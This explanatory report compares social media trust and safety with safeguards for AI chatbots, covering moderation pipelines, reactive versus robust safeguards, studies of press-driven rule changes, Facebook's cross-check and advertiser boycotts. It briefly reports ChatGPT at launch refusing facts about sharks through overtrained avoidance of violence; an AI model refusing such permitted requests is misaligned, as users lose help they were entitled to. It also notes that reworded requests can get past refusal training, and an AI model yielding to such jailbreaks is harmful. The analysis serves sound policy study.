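# What social media trust and safety shows about AI safeguards built in reaction to incidents

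## What trust and safety is and why it is compared with AI safeguards

Trust and safety refers to the teams and practices that online services use to write and enforce rules against abuse. Its most visible part is content moderation, which means finding, judging and acting on user content that may break those rules. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field also includes people who tackle fraud, people who process police requests, and engineers who automate the rules.

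Almost no technology company had a trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, and early efforts mostly targeted abuse such as spam. Then Facebook, YouTube and Twitter made enormous numbers of people's posts public, and journalists and regulators began to scrutinize what the companies removed and left up. The companies hired policy staff and moderators and built detection software, according to TSPA, in response to that scrutiny and sometimes because they had seen the gaps themselves. It is hard to tell from a general history how much each motive mattered, which is a reason to look at particular episodes.

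Companies that build chatbots and other generative AI systems now face hostile headlines, lawsuits and legislative hearings, as social media companies have, and some have hired people who worked in trust and safety. They rely on safeguards, meaning any measures an AI developer uses to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Social media companies' two decades of experience helps show whether safeguards introduced after a scandal stop the people who cause the harm or mostly just end the scandal.

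### How a platform moderates a post

A scammer might use a social network to advertise a flat that does not exist. They post copied photographs of a pleasant flat, list a low rent, and ask for a deposit before any viewing.

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the path such a post would take. It draws on two years of discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The path is simplified, and individual companies may not follow it exactly.

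Trust and safety work begins with a written rule, before anyone posts. A platform might ban fraud, for example. Moderators would have to guess what counts as fraud from the word alone, so the platform also writes detailed guidelines for them and trains software on examples. The guidelines grow over time. In 2010 about a dozen Facebook employees worked from a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, and the rules eventually ran to hundreds of pages for thousands of moderators, most of them employed by outside contractors.

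When the advertisement arrives, an automated system compares it with a database of material the platform has already banned. One method, hash matching, recognises copies of known files by comparing short digital fingerprints. The post may never appear if its photographs featured in an earlier scam, but if they are new, it typically goes live within seconds.

Someone or something then has to find the post. A classifier, meaning software that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule, may flag it. A reader who has lost a deposit may report it, or the platform's investigators may come across it. The post then joins a queue for human review. Because the queue is long, algorithms order it, for instance by the severity of the suspected harm or by how many people are likely to see each item. The advertisement often stays up in the meantime. If the platform took down every reported post before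 checking it, anyone could silence an honest landlord by reporting him.

A moderator who decides that the post breaks the rule can respond in several ways. Deletion is the most common, according to the curriculum that TSPA publishes for the profession. The platform can also suspend the account, ban it permanently, or refer a serious crime to the police. Other measures leave the content online but show it to fewer people or add a warning label. Demonetisation also leaves content up but withholds advertising income from it. It would be useless against the fake flat, and platforms often use it on material that they allow but advertisers dislike. Google lists demonetisation among its enforcement actions, and X's *Our range of enforcement options* includes limits on a post's visibility.

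The person who posted the advertisement can usually appeal. Sometimes the person who reported it can appeal too, if the moderator left it up.

The last step is measurement. Removals are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because a high number may mean good detection or many scams. Facebook therefore publishes prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content, and YouTube and Snap publish a similar rate. These rates can also mislead, because the average may be low while one group of users sees a lot of rule-breaking content. Ofcom notes that outside experts have asked for figures that would show this. The whole process limits how many people see the advertisement but cannot guarantee that nobody will.

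In the United States, the company makes most of these choices. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it. A tenant who loses a deposit generally cannot sue the platform over the advertisement, so much of the pressure to remove such posts has come from sources other than lawsuits. Many lawyers doubt that the protection extends to text a chatbot writes.

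### The layers of an AI developer's safeguards

Now suppose the same person asks a chatbot to write the advertisement and some friendly messages for tenants who are getting worried. There is no post yet and no other reader to report it, so the developer has to work with the conversation itself.

AI developers can first add safeguards during training. They can filter the text a model learns from, and they then adjust its behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which people or another AI model grade sample answers and a mathematical procedure makes answers like the well-graded ones more likely. If the graders marked down answers that help with fraud, the model will tend to refuse such requests.

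The developer can put filters around the trained model. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. According to Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, written by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, most teams display the answer while the output filter is still checking it, betting that most answers are fine. So a user may see the start of the scam message before the filter catches it.

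Safeguards can also apply to a user's account. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, pointed out that OpenAI's usage policy already allowed it to suspend people who used its models for fraud or malware. Monitoring gives the developer grounds for doing so. One request for a rental advertisement is ordinary, since an honest landlord would type much the same words, but forty requests in a day for flats in forty cities look suspicious. Account bans have the same weakness here as on social media platforms, where banned people can open new accounts.

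Appeals and measurement have less settled counterparts in AI safeguards. Gahntz suggested that AI companies might report how often they reject prompts and why, as platforms report removals. But a count of refusals, like a count of removals, leaves out what the safeguards missed. A developer would need something closer to prevalence, an estimate of how much harmful help gets through.

Dave Willner thinks AI safeguards rely on the same underlying work as content moderation. Willner started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, wrote the company's first systematic content policies, and later became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He explained his view in a March 2024 talk at Harvard, reproduced in Iyer (2024), *Transcript*. He argued that moderation consists of values (what the rules should be) and classification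 (sorting actual items under the rules), and that it mostly fails at classification. Reinforcement learning depends on the same sorting, because somebody has to decide which sample answers are good. In his view, input and output filters are moderation techniques wrapped around a model.

His most striking evidence is that twelve Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse agreed only about 40% of the time when each decided independently which items to report. He was speaking from memory and did not explain how he measured agreement, so the figure should be treated with some caution. His example from AI is that ChatGPT, when it launched, would not give facts about sharks because its training against violence had gone too far.

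This shared weakness may be shrinking. Willner also said that within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and a few engineers had it matching his own moderation decisions more than 90% of the time. One expert's decisions can be wrong, and Willner has an interest in the approach. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard lists him as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content. Still, if sorting content gets much easier, some platform failures will be a poor guide to what AI developers can do.

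### Reactive, advance, robust and reputation-adequate safeguards

Suppose a newspaper reports the flat scam, and the platform responds by blocking every advertisement that contains the words "deposit before viewing". This is a reactive safeguard, because the company added it in response to a known harm. An advance safeguard is in place before the harm it addresses has occurred. For example, while designing its housing section, the company could have asked how a fraudster would use it and required landlords to prove their identity. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* calls this practice Safety by Design.

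Trust and safety professionals also use "reactive" more narrowly, for enforcement that begins only after someone flags an item. They would call a classifier that scans every upload proactive, but it is still a reactive safeguard in this report's sense if the company built it in response to a scandal.

A safeguard's strength is separate from its timing. A robust safeguard holds against people who keep trying to defeat it, including in cases nobody has reported. A reputation-adequate safeguard is good enough to end the bad publicity, whether or not it stops determined offenders. The phrase filter will probably satisfy the newspaper, whose reporter finds that the original wording no longer works, but the fraudster writes "holding fee" instead. Similarly, an AI developer can train its model to refuse the exact request that a journalist quoted, while a reworded version still gets through. A jailbreak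 is an input designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Robustness is a matter of degree. The identity check is harder to get round than the phrase filter, though people do steal documents.

Whether a safeguard is built before or after an incident doesn't determine how robust it is. A reactive safeguard can also cover more than the case that prompted it. Gahntz describes how Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, blocked downloads in 2022 of a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the message board 4chan. The site then expanded its code of conduct and published guidelines for handling similar high-risk content in the future.

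In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who worked on digital safety at TikTok, makes a related distinction between minimum compliance, which means doing the least that avoids liability, and risk management, which means doing the most to prevent harm while still meeting the company's objectives. She also argues that adding safety after launch is "exponentially costlier and less effective" than building it in. She gives no figures for this strong claim, but her example of a delayed response is more persuasive. Platforms tolerated years of Islamic State propaganda before they set up a shared database for recognising terrorist material.

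### Who draws the comparison, and what they conclude

People who compare AI with social media mostly agree that the platforms did badly, but they disagree about why, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

Napoli and Adi (2025) argue in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again* that social media policy treated innovation as a guiding principle, relied too much on companies to regulate themselves, and lacked a dedicated regulator. They see these governance missteps as directly applicable to generative AI, where the stakes may be higher. Appel (2025) is more hopeful in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. She recommends that companies and regulators counter political bias and the perception of it, address specific worries such as young people's wellbeing while investing in trust and safety, support social science research, and take a more global view.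 She thinks borrowing from the platforms' experience would save effort and prevent avoidable mistakes.

Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, come closest to a theory of reactive safeguards. Both sit on the Oversight Board, an independent body that Facebook established and funded in 2020 to review its content decisions. They write that scandals over election interference, mental health and mass violence forced social media companies to take safety more seriously. They call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin" by comparison, noting that Meta AI's use policy is just over three pages long, while the community standards for Meta's social networks run to roughly 80. The comparison is not quite fair, because a use policy tells customers what they may do, while much of what governs a chatbot's answers is in its training and in separate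 documents that describe how the model should behave. Carozza and Nossel are more convincing when they ask that users be able to challenge a harmful answer and, in severe cases, reach a human being.

Willner said the public blames bad moderation on platforms being indifferent, greedy or malicious. Perhaps they are, but he thinks the root of the problem is that they are unable to sort content well. If he is right, a scandal can change a company's rule and its intentions and still leave its performance about the same, whereas if the critics of governance are right, pressure works, at least while it lasts. Both explanations may apply, since a company can lack both the will and the skill. Colleagues in the field recognise Willner's description of the work. Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, written after a podcast interview with Willner and an OpenAI safety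 researcher, concluded that they were doing the familiar job, with the same trade-offs and the same users working against them.

Forum AI's essay argues that AI developers should not copy all of social media's approach to trust and safety. The essay, from a company whose business is evaluating chatbot answers, puts the AI industry roughly where social media was around 2010. It argues that platforms wasted years on the yes-or-no question of whether a post should stay up, and that AI developers can ask what a good answer would be and should put most of their effort into training models to give one. This seems right for medical advice or a political argument. It helps less with the man advertising a flat that doesn't exist, because the developer still has to decide whether the model should write his advertisement.

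### Four questions for each episode

Much of this writing is opinion or testimony, often from people with a stake in the answer. It draws on the history of social media as a whole and seldom traces a single rule from the scandal that produced it to what had become of it some years later. Four questions make it possible to trace a rule this way.

The demands on a company depend on whether it is responding to a newspaper story, an advertisers' boycott, a new law or a fraudster's latest trick, and it can meet some of these demands without reducing the underlying abuse.

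A platform's response to an incident should also cover cases nobody had reported. Deleting only the advertisement that a newspaper wrote about addresses the bad press but leaves any similar advertisements up. Prevalence figures, where they exist, help check for this because they estimate what users saw, not just what they complained about.

Checking whether the rule lasted means looking again after attention has moved on, when budgets come up for review and the staff who pushed for it may have left.

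Some offenders give up after a platform acts against them. Adaptive offenders change their wording, accounts or methods after each enforcement action and come back. Others move to a service with looser rules, a pattern known as displacement. In that case, a ban can improve one platform's figures while the fraudster keeps collecting deposits elsewhere.

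## How news coverage changes platform rules

When a newspaper exposes something ugly on a platform, the company can apologise and wait for the story to pass, or it can change something. In their 2016 conference paper *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie describe a usual course of events that starts with a "public shock", a public moment that exposes how a platform works and calls it to account. The shock may be an outside event such as a storm, a beheading video that spreads on the platform, or a press exposé of something users did not know, such as the fact that people as well as software picked Facebook's trending topics.

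An outcry sometimes follows. Users complain, or journalists complain on their behalf, and commentators add broader criticisms they already wanted to make. Many shocks end there, with a quick apology. If the critics press hard and publicly enough, the company may make an exception to its normal practice.

### From a public shock to an exception

The two scholars' main example is Uber, a taxi app rather than a social network, whose case they follow for more than two years. New York City shut its subway on 29 October 2012 as Hurricane Sandy approached, and flooding kept many tunnels closed after the storm. Demand for cars rose, so Uber's software automatically raised fares, reportedly to more than double the normal price in many cases. Uber first responded to complaints by arguing that higher fares would bring out more drivers. On 1 November, it halted the increases, promised drivers double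 their normal fee and gave up its own 20% cut. The offer ended a day later, having reportedly cost Uber $100,000.

New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to keep its fares in emergencies below those of the three most expensive days in the previous two months. Uber applied this cap across the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in a shop in Sydney, and people fleeing the area found fares at up to four times the usual level. Uber again dropped the increase after criticism, offered refunds and free rides, and apologised.

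Ananny and Gillespie point out that a company makes an exception on its own terms, limits it to stated circumstances and can quietly undo it later. They suspect that Uber studied its past prices and chose a cap that fares would rarely reach, though they offer no internal documents to prove it. Someone also has to decide when the exception applies. When a blizzard threatened New York, Uber said it would use the cap only if the state declared an emergency. People arguing about whether fares should surge during a hurricane also take it for granted that they may surge on other days.

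Their paper also describes a more encouraging case. After the same hurricane, more than 1,400 Airbnb hosts offered their homes free to displaced people and pressed the company to waive its fees. Airbnb then built a disaster-response feature for future emergencies, and it waived fees again during the Louisiana floods of 2016, although it set the start and end dates itself. One emergency had led to a procedure that Airbnb was still using four years later, probably in part because the procedure cost the company little.

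Companies whose products learn from data can also answer critics by saying that the product is improving. When Google's image software labelled black people's faces as gorillas, Google apologised, and a week later it said the problem had gone because its algorithm was improving. According to Ananny and Gillespie, Google had not corrected the specific fault and treated the criticism as one more piece of input.

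### Measuring the effect on published rules

Case studies tend to favour scandals that led to changes, since few people write about the ones a company waited out. Katzenbach (2024), in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting*, called the earlier evidence anecdotal and qualitative, and announced what he believed was the first attempt to measure the effect of news coverage on platform rules at scale. He, first author Nahema Marchal and five other researchers published the study in *Political Communication* in 2024.

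The researchers collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 American and British outlets published between January 2005 and January 2021. They kept the 19,560 that named one of the platforms in the headline and discussed it as a company, not just as the place where something happened. They labelled about a thousand sentences by hand and used them to train software to recognise criticism of a company. The software was about 80% accurate, so its classification of any single article is rough. It classed 34% of the articles as negative, and the great majority of those concerned Facebook.

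The researchers counted 252 substantial changes in an archive of the companies' policy documents between 2007 and 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. The count covers terms of service and privacy policies at all three companies, but community guidelines only at Facebook and Twitter. The YouTube figure therefore excludes changes to the document that sets out what people may post, and the total combines changes to rules about abuse with changes to rules about personal data.

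The researchers wanted to know whether a company changes its rules sooner when bad press has been building up. They used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before a relapse, and treated a rule change as the event. Because a company can change its rules many times, they chose a version for recurrent events, which restarts the clock after each change. They also reset the count of negative articles after each change, assuming that a new rule relieves the pressure, and allowed a week for a company to respond to coverage.

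The hazard is the chance that the next rule change comes in a given week, if it hasn't come already. A hazard ratio is the number that chance is multiplied by when another factor rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A ratio above 1 means changes tend to come sooner, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to come later.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Change in the chance of a new rule |
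|---|---|---|
| Negative coverage since the last change, per unit | 1.06 | 6% higher |
| Other coverage of the platform, per unit | 0.97 | 3% lower |
| Total coverage, per unit | 0.98 | 2% lower |
| Coverage of regulatory action against the platform, per unit | 0.87 | 13% lower |
| A competitor changed its rules in the same interval (yes or no) | 0.68 | 32% lower |

A unit of negative coverage is one step in the running tally, which probably means one more negative article. Each unit multiplies the chance of a rule change by 1.06, so ten more units multiply it by about 1.8 (1.06 to the tenth power). That would raise a 5% chance of a rule change in a given week to about 9%. The arithmetic only makes sense for modest differences, because a hundred more units would multiply the chance by about 340, which isn't realistic.

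The figure for regulation is surprising, since one would expect a company under investigation to improve its rules, but it is not enough to conclude that regulators slow reform. The researchers measured regulatory pressure by counting news articles about it, so the figure does not show the effect of laws or fines. Companies may also delay changes until they know what a new law will require. And because all the running totals grow over time, their separate effects are hard to distinguish.

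The researchers had also thought companies might copy one another, but they found the reverse. They use this finding to argue against a rival explanation, that new and unexpected events force the whole industry to act. If that were true, the companies should have tended to change their rules at around the same time.

The association between bad press and rule changes did not differ with a company's quarterly income, even though news stories can cost a company money, as when press reports set off an advertisers' boycott of YouTube in 2017. The association was also no stronger for negative articles about a platform's policies, which had a ratio of 1.05, than for negative articles in general. This is more consistent with companies protecting their reputations than with companies taking advice on their rules.

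The hazard ratio changed over time, which violates the standard model's assumption that it stays constant (the proportional-hazards assumption). The association was strongest in the first three months after a rule change and lasted until about 32 weeks, after which the estimate turned negative and became much less certain. The ratio of 1.06 is therefore an average over periods that differ considerably. The 32 weeks also don't indicate how long a rule survives, because the researchers did not track what happened to each rule.

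Rule changes might cause bad press, rather than the other way round. To check, the researchers looked for a change in negative coverage one to four weeks after each new rule and found no significant effect. If a new rule were usually enough to end a scandal, negative coverage should have fallen in those weeks, but the check found no clear sign of that. However, four weeks is a short time, and the check could have missed a small effect.

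The study is observational, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that bad press causes rule changes. A scandal can alarm a company's staff as well as attract journalists, and the staff might have changed the rule without the coverage. The count of published rules also treats a stricter rule, a looser one and a reworded privacy clause alike, and it cannot show whether anyone enforced them. Some rules written under pressure did not last, such as Facebook's pause on political advertising after the 2020 American election, which it lifted the following March.

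### How publicity set priorities inside Facebook

Enforcement depends on how a company's staff spend their time. Sophie Zhang worked at Facebook for nearly three years as a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and followers from bots or people running false accounts. Facebook fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo on the company's internal message board, and BuzzFeed News published large parts of it that month.

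Zhang called it "an open secret" among colleagues working on elections that fear of bad publicity drove most of Facebook's short-term decisions. At a summit in 2020, she wrote, someone told her directly that anything in the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* would get higher priority. A leader in her part of the company told her that her work on political manipulation had little impact, because a problem that mattered would have attracted attention and become a "press fire". By that reasoning, the company relies on newspapers to detect problems and does not count any that reporters have missed.

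Zhang described something close to an experiment. In February 2019 a NATO researcher told Facebook that he had obtained fake Russian activity involving a prominent American politician, which the company had missed, and that he would brief Congress the next day. Zhang quickly investigated and removed it. Within a month or two the researcher tried again, but this time he waited half a year and then sent his report to the press, which caused the uproar. Her account implies that nobody at Facebook had dealt with the second batch in the meantime.

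In Honduras, Zhang found thousands of fake accounts and pages boosting President Juan Orlando Hernández. An administrator of the president's own Facebook page openly ran hundreds of them. Facebook's leaders took nine months to act on her findings. The company announced a takedown in July 2019, but the operation returned to a similar size within two weeks, and Zhang wrote that it was still active a year later. In Azerbaijan, employees working office hours posted millions of comments from fake accounts against the opposition and critical news outlets. Zhang connected the network to the ruling party. Facebook began investigating a year after she reported it and had not finished when she left.

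Facebook's written policy was much stricter than this. Its *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) promises the broadest enforcement against operations run for governments, including removing everything the people behind them have on the platform. It also describes continuous monitoring for networks that try to return. A researcher who counted published rules would find none missing.

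In *Facebook whistleblower*, an Associated Press interview, Ortutay (2021) asked Zhang what happened to countries that were not on Facebook's priority list. Zhang replied that the company did act in small countries, but mostly after tips from opposition groups, charities, reporters or intelligence agencies. In Honduras, nobody outside the company was complaining. According to BuzzFeed News, she had blamed such failures in her memo on a lack of resources and a tendency to focus on publicity risks, and had said that Facebook's leaders were not malicious. By the time of the interview, she no longer accepted the company's explanation that it could not train people fast enough. She argued that if Facebook had thought the work important, it would have tried much harder to keep the staff who did it.

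Publicity sometimes led to a response that went beyond the reported case. In April 2020 the press reported that fake accounts were active on the Spanish Health Ministry's page. Zhang helped find and remove 672,000 fake accounts, which had also been active on similar targets in other countries, including the United States. Once someone was investigating the network, they could trace it well beyond the ministry's page.

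Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, responded to the memo publicly. According to The Quint's *Facebook Turning Blind Eye to Political Abuse Globally*, he wrote that Zhang was describing fake likes, which Facebook routinely removed using automated detection, and that the company prioritized the most urgent and harmful threats, which did not include fake likes. By May 2021, according to the statement Ortutay quotes, Facebook had taken down more than 150 networks of fake accounts, about half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

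Rosen has a point, because no company can investigate everything at once and some of what Zhang found was fake likes. But his description does not fit Azerbaijan, where the accounts wrote harassing comments, and the number of networks removed does not show how Facebook chose them. Zhang is one witness, and by her own account the company thought she was underperforming. Still, her claims are specific enough to check, and Ortutay notes that Facebook disputed the importance of her facts but not the facts themselves.

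### Myanmar and the limits of foreign attention

The *Political Communication* study warns that its result may not hold in what it calls secondary markets, where platforms may care less about bad press. Events in Myanmar suggest how much can go wrong in such a market before a company reacts. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) reports that in 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news media. In 2016 Facebook let publishers worldwide join Instant Articles, a programme through which they could earn money from their articles. A year later only two of the top ten publishers in Myanmar were legitimate, and by 2018 none were, because fake news and clickbait sites had replaced them.

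These figures do not prove that Instant Articles caused the decline, although it gave clickbait sites a good reason to chase readers. The figures come from CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook itself ran, so the company could have seen what was happening without a foreign correspondent's reporting.

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority who had long been a target of hatred on Facebook. Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief a year later, on the day that United Nations investigators published their findings. By then more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Outside pressure produced a response, but far too late for the people it might have protected. A lack of press attention was one cause of the delay, and another was that Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese.

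Better figures might have made up for some of the missing press attention. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane argues that platforms must have estimates of how common each kind of abuse is, because they need samples of posts sorted by people to train their classifiers. She thinks they keep these estimates private because nobody forces them to publish. A worldwide figure would help very little. If a country accounts for 1% of all views, and the prevalence of hate speech there rises from the world average to ten times that level, the worldwide figure goes up by only 9%. Estimates for each country would show the problem even if no newspaper had an office there.

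### Cross-check and the protection of prominent accounts

At home, too, Facebook could know about a problem long before it became a scandal. Its cross-check system gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. In September 2021, Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system exempted some of these users from some or all of the rules, based on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from the company. Cross-check covered millions of people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*.

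Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes Horwitz's account of a confidential 2019 review, in which Facebook's reviewers found that favouritism towards some users was widespread and "not publicly defensible". They wrote that these users, unlike everyone else, could break the rules without consequences. The company had these findings about two years before the newspaper reported the story.

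Things moved faster after publication, at least at first. Within days, the Oversight Board announced that it would look into the matter. A week later the company, which soon renamed itself Meta, formally asked the Board for advice. The Board accepted the request in October 2021 and published its opinion in December 2022. Meta had told the Board that cross-check advanced its human rights commitments, but the Board concluded that the system seemed to serve business concerns more directly, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reported.

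Meta promised to make the system more effective, accountable and equitable, but did not abolish it. In a notice, Meta gives one part of the programme a new name from April 2024, so some form of extra review was still running more than two years after the story. This result was broader and lasted longer than Uber's one-day offer of double pay. It also required an independent body with the right to question Meta, and most newspaper stories do not prompt such a body to act.

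### Whether press pressure leads to excessive removal

In updates to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta explains that it built the system, which gave some removals a second look, to prevent over-enforcement, meaning action against posts that break no rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is associated with the broader worry that press pressure makes platforms remove too much. A company that wants to avoid headlines has a reason to err towards removal, because a harmful post that stays up may become a news story that names the company, while removing a harmless post usually upsets only the person who wrote it.

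Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board noted, in a statement reprinted by TipRanks, that the company would make a million mistakes a day even if 99% of those decisions were right.

A hurried response could increase wrongful removals. Suppose that one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of those posts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million posts, it would flag 900 that break the rule and 9,990 that do not. A platform can avoid many of these mistakes by removing only the posts that the classifier rates most likely to break the rule and sending doubtful ones to human reviewers. After a scandal, the quickest way to show results is to lower the rating required for removal, which also removes more innocent posts.

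This shows that excessive removal is likely under pressure, but not how often the press has caused it. Some wrongful removals have other causes. In Azerbaijan, a person who managed social media accounts for news organisations told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had taken down activists' accounts and pages after trolls reported them, and that it took weeks to get one page restored. Publicity can also push a company to allow more. The #FreeTheNipple campaign led Instagram to revise its nudity rules after an outcry over its inconsistent enforcement.

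Cross-check may be the best evidence that publicity distorts removals, though in a different way than Cato's argument suggests. Wrongly removing a celebrity's post is likely to make the news, and celebrities were among the people who got extra review, while ordinary users did not. Testing whether scandals lead to more wrongful removals for ordinary users would require comparing the share of removals that were wrong before and after each scandal. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for that figure because many people never appeal, but a sharp rise in them after bad press would still give Cato's argument some support.

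## How advertisers change what platforms allow

Press criticism does more damage to a platform when it reaches advertisers. Large social media platforms earn nearly all their money from advertising (Hill, 2025, *Stop hate for profit*). An advertiser that leaves takes its budget with it, while readers who leave because they dislike what they see never paid the platform. The changes that would bring an advertiser back are often different from those a reader or a journalist would ask for.

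### Why a platform funded by advertising moderates

A platform has a reason to moderate even if its advertisers care only about the size of the audience. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) shows this with a model of a single platform. Users are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are, and more extreme users enjoy posting more. Everyone sees every post and dislikes those more extreme than their own. The platform sets a limit, deletes every post above it without error, and loses the users whose posts it deletes. Advertisers pay a fixed amount per user, regardless of what users post.

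If the platform draws the line at y, and everyone between x and y stays, a user at point x gets a benefit of

αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Here α measures how much people enjoy posting, v is the pleasure of reading, and the last term is the annoyance of reading all the posts between x and y. Users stay as long as the total isn't negative.

If α is 0.5 and v is 0.32, a platform that deletes nothing keeps 72% of users, because the mildest 28% find it too unpleasant and stay away. If it deletes everything above 0.8, it loses the most extreme 20%, but all the mild users stay and the audience rises to 80%. A stricter line at 0.6 would leave only 60%, since there are no more mild users to win back. If α doubles to 1, so that people care more about posting, the platform keeps 83% of users without moderation and 80% with the line at 0.8, so it does best to leave everything up. Neither calculation includes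 the harm a post does to anyone outside the platform.

Liu and colleagues also compare advertising with subscriptions. A platform that charges its users can raise the price when the site becomes more pleasant to read, and it always gains from better moderation software. A platform that sells advertising does not always gain from better software, because it earns the same from an irritated user who stays as from a contented one. The inability to sort content well, which Dave Willner sees as the main reason platforms fail, may therefore be partly a choice if the company would earn little by fixing it.

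The advertisers in this model have no reputations to lose. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, add that worry. In their model, too, there is one platform, and it carries a fixed amount of safe content plus some unsafe content that is not plainly illegal. Users join free, dislike advertisements, and may either like or dislike the unsafe content. An advertiser's gain from joining is

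rn − λθ − p

where n is the number of users, r is what each user is worth to the advertiser, θ is the amount of unsafe content left on the platform, λ is the damage to the advertiser's reputation from each unit of it, and p is the price of the advertisement.

Stricter moderation changes what an advertiser will pay in two ways. It reduces the damage that unsafe content does to the advertiser's name, which Madio and Quinn call the brand-safety effect, and it changes the number of users, which they call the eyeball effect. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users worth one cent each to an advertiser, and its unsafe content does $3 of damage to the advertiser's name. The advertiser would pay up to $7. If the platform removes half the unsafe content and 200 users leave because they liked it, the audience is worth $8 and the damage falls to $1.50, so the advertiser would pay only up to $6.50. If only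 100 users leave, it would pay up to $7.50. The platform must also pay for moderation, and each increase in strictness costs more than the last.

A platform may therefore rationally remove nothing if its users like unsafe content enough and advertisers risk little from it. Madio and Quinn find that a platform can also remove too much, when users hardly care about the unsafe content but advertisers would lose a lot from it. They find this even though their standard for "too much" is tilted towards removal, since it leaves out users' enjoyment of unsafe content. In their model, some plausible remedies lead to less moderation. A tax on advertising revenue does so because each advertiser the platform wins back is worth less to it. Stronger competition for users also tends to reduce moderation.

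### Why advertisers prefer separation to removal

In both models, moderation means removing content. Advertisers usually want only to keep their advertisements away from it. Suppose a drinks company's advertisement runs before a terrorist group's recruitment video. Once the platform stops placing advertisements on that video, nobody can photograph the company's logo beside it, which solves the company's problem even if just as many people watch the video. Deleting the video would do little more for the company, and the platform would lose the viewers.

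Labeling content instead of deleting it also lets platforms serve advertisers with different standards. A studio promoting a war film may be happy to advertise beside footage that a baby food maker would avoid. With labels, the platform can show the studio's ads beside that footage and keep the baby food ads away from it.

YouTube's tools work on this principle. *The algorithmic dance* (Kumar, 2019) describes how, after 2017, YouTube let advertisers exclude five broad kinds of video: tragedy and conflict, sensitive social issues, sexually suggestive content, sensational and shocking content, and profanity. Advertisers could instead choose one of three ready-made selections of videos, and YouTube recommended the middle one. The label "sensitive social issues" covered news commentary, documentaries and educational films about wars. These videos all stayed on YouTube, but an advertiser could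 avoid them by ticking a box.

In Madio and Quinn's terms, keeping advertisements away from unsafe content lowers λ, because the content then does advertisers less damage. Where moderation is cheap, the platform in their model removes more content as λ rises, so better separation should lead it to remove less. If that reasoning is right, a platform that becomes very good at separation loses part of its commercial reason to take unsafe content down.

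Some advertisers object to a platform as a whole, and tools that control where their ads appear cannot resolve that objection. When Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising space, classed it as a high risk for brands. Madio and Quinn mention luxury brands, such as Balenciaga, that paused their advertising or left.

### The 2017 YouTube boycott

In early 2017 Alexi Mostrous of the *Times* of London revealed that software was placing well-known brands' advertisements on websites and YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. The British government and several companies withdrew their advertising, and Parliament summoned Google, YouTube's owner, to explain. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) reports that Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo and McDonald's had also pulled their advertisements by late March. According to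 news reports, as many as 250 large advertisers threatened to do the same.

The $750 million in Ingram's headline was a forecast. Analysts at Nomura Instinet thought the boycott and the cost of fixing the problem might reduce YouTube's revenue for the year, which they estimated at $10.2 billion, by up to 7.5%. RBC Capital Markets expected hardly any effect because the affected business brought in only about a tenth of Google's revenue. YouTube still treated the boycott as a serious threat. It refunded advertisers for ads that had already run, which Kumar calls unprecedented in the digital era, and hired more people to review videos.

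YouTube also changed who could earn money. Video makers get a share of advertising income through the YouTube Partner Program. The programme was selective when it began in 2007, but in 2012 YouTube removed almost every barrier to joining, and people acting in bad faith joined too, according to *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023). In April 2017 YouTube began to require 10,000 lifetime views before a channel could earn advertising income. It published guidelines on which videos were "advertiser-friendly" and withheld income from those that were not. Videos about war, terrorism or sexual abuse were generally unsuitable, even when they were news or had no graphic images.

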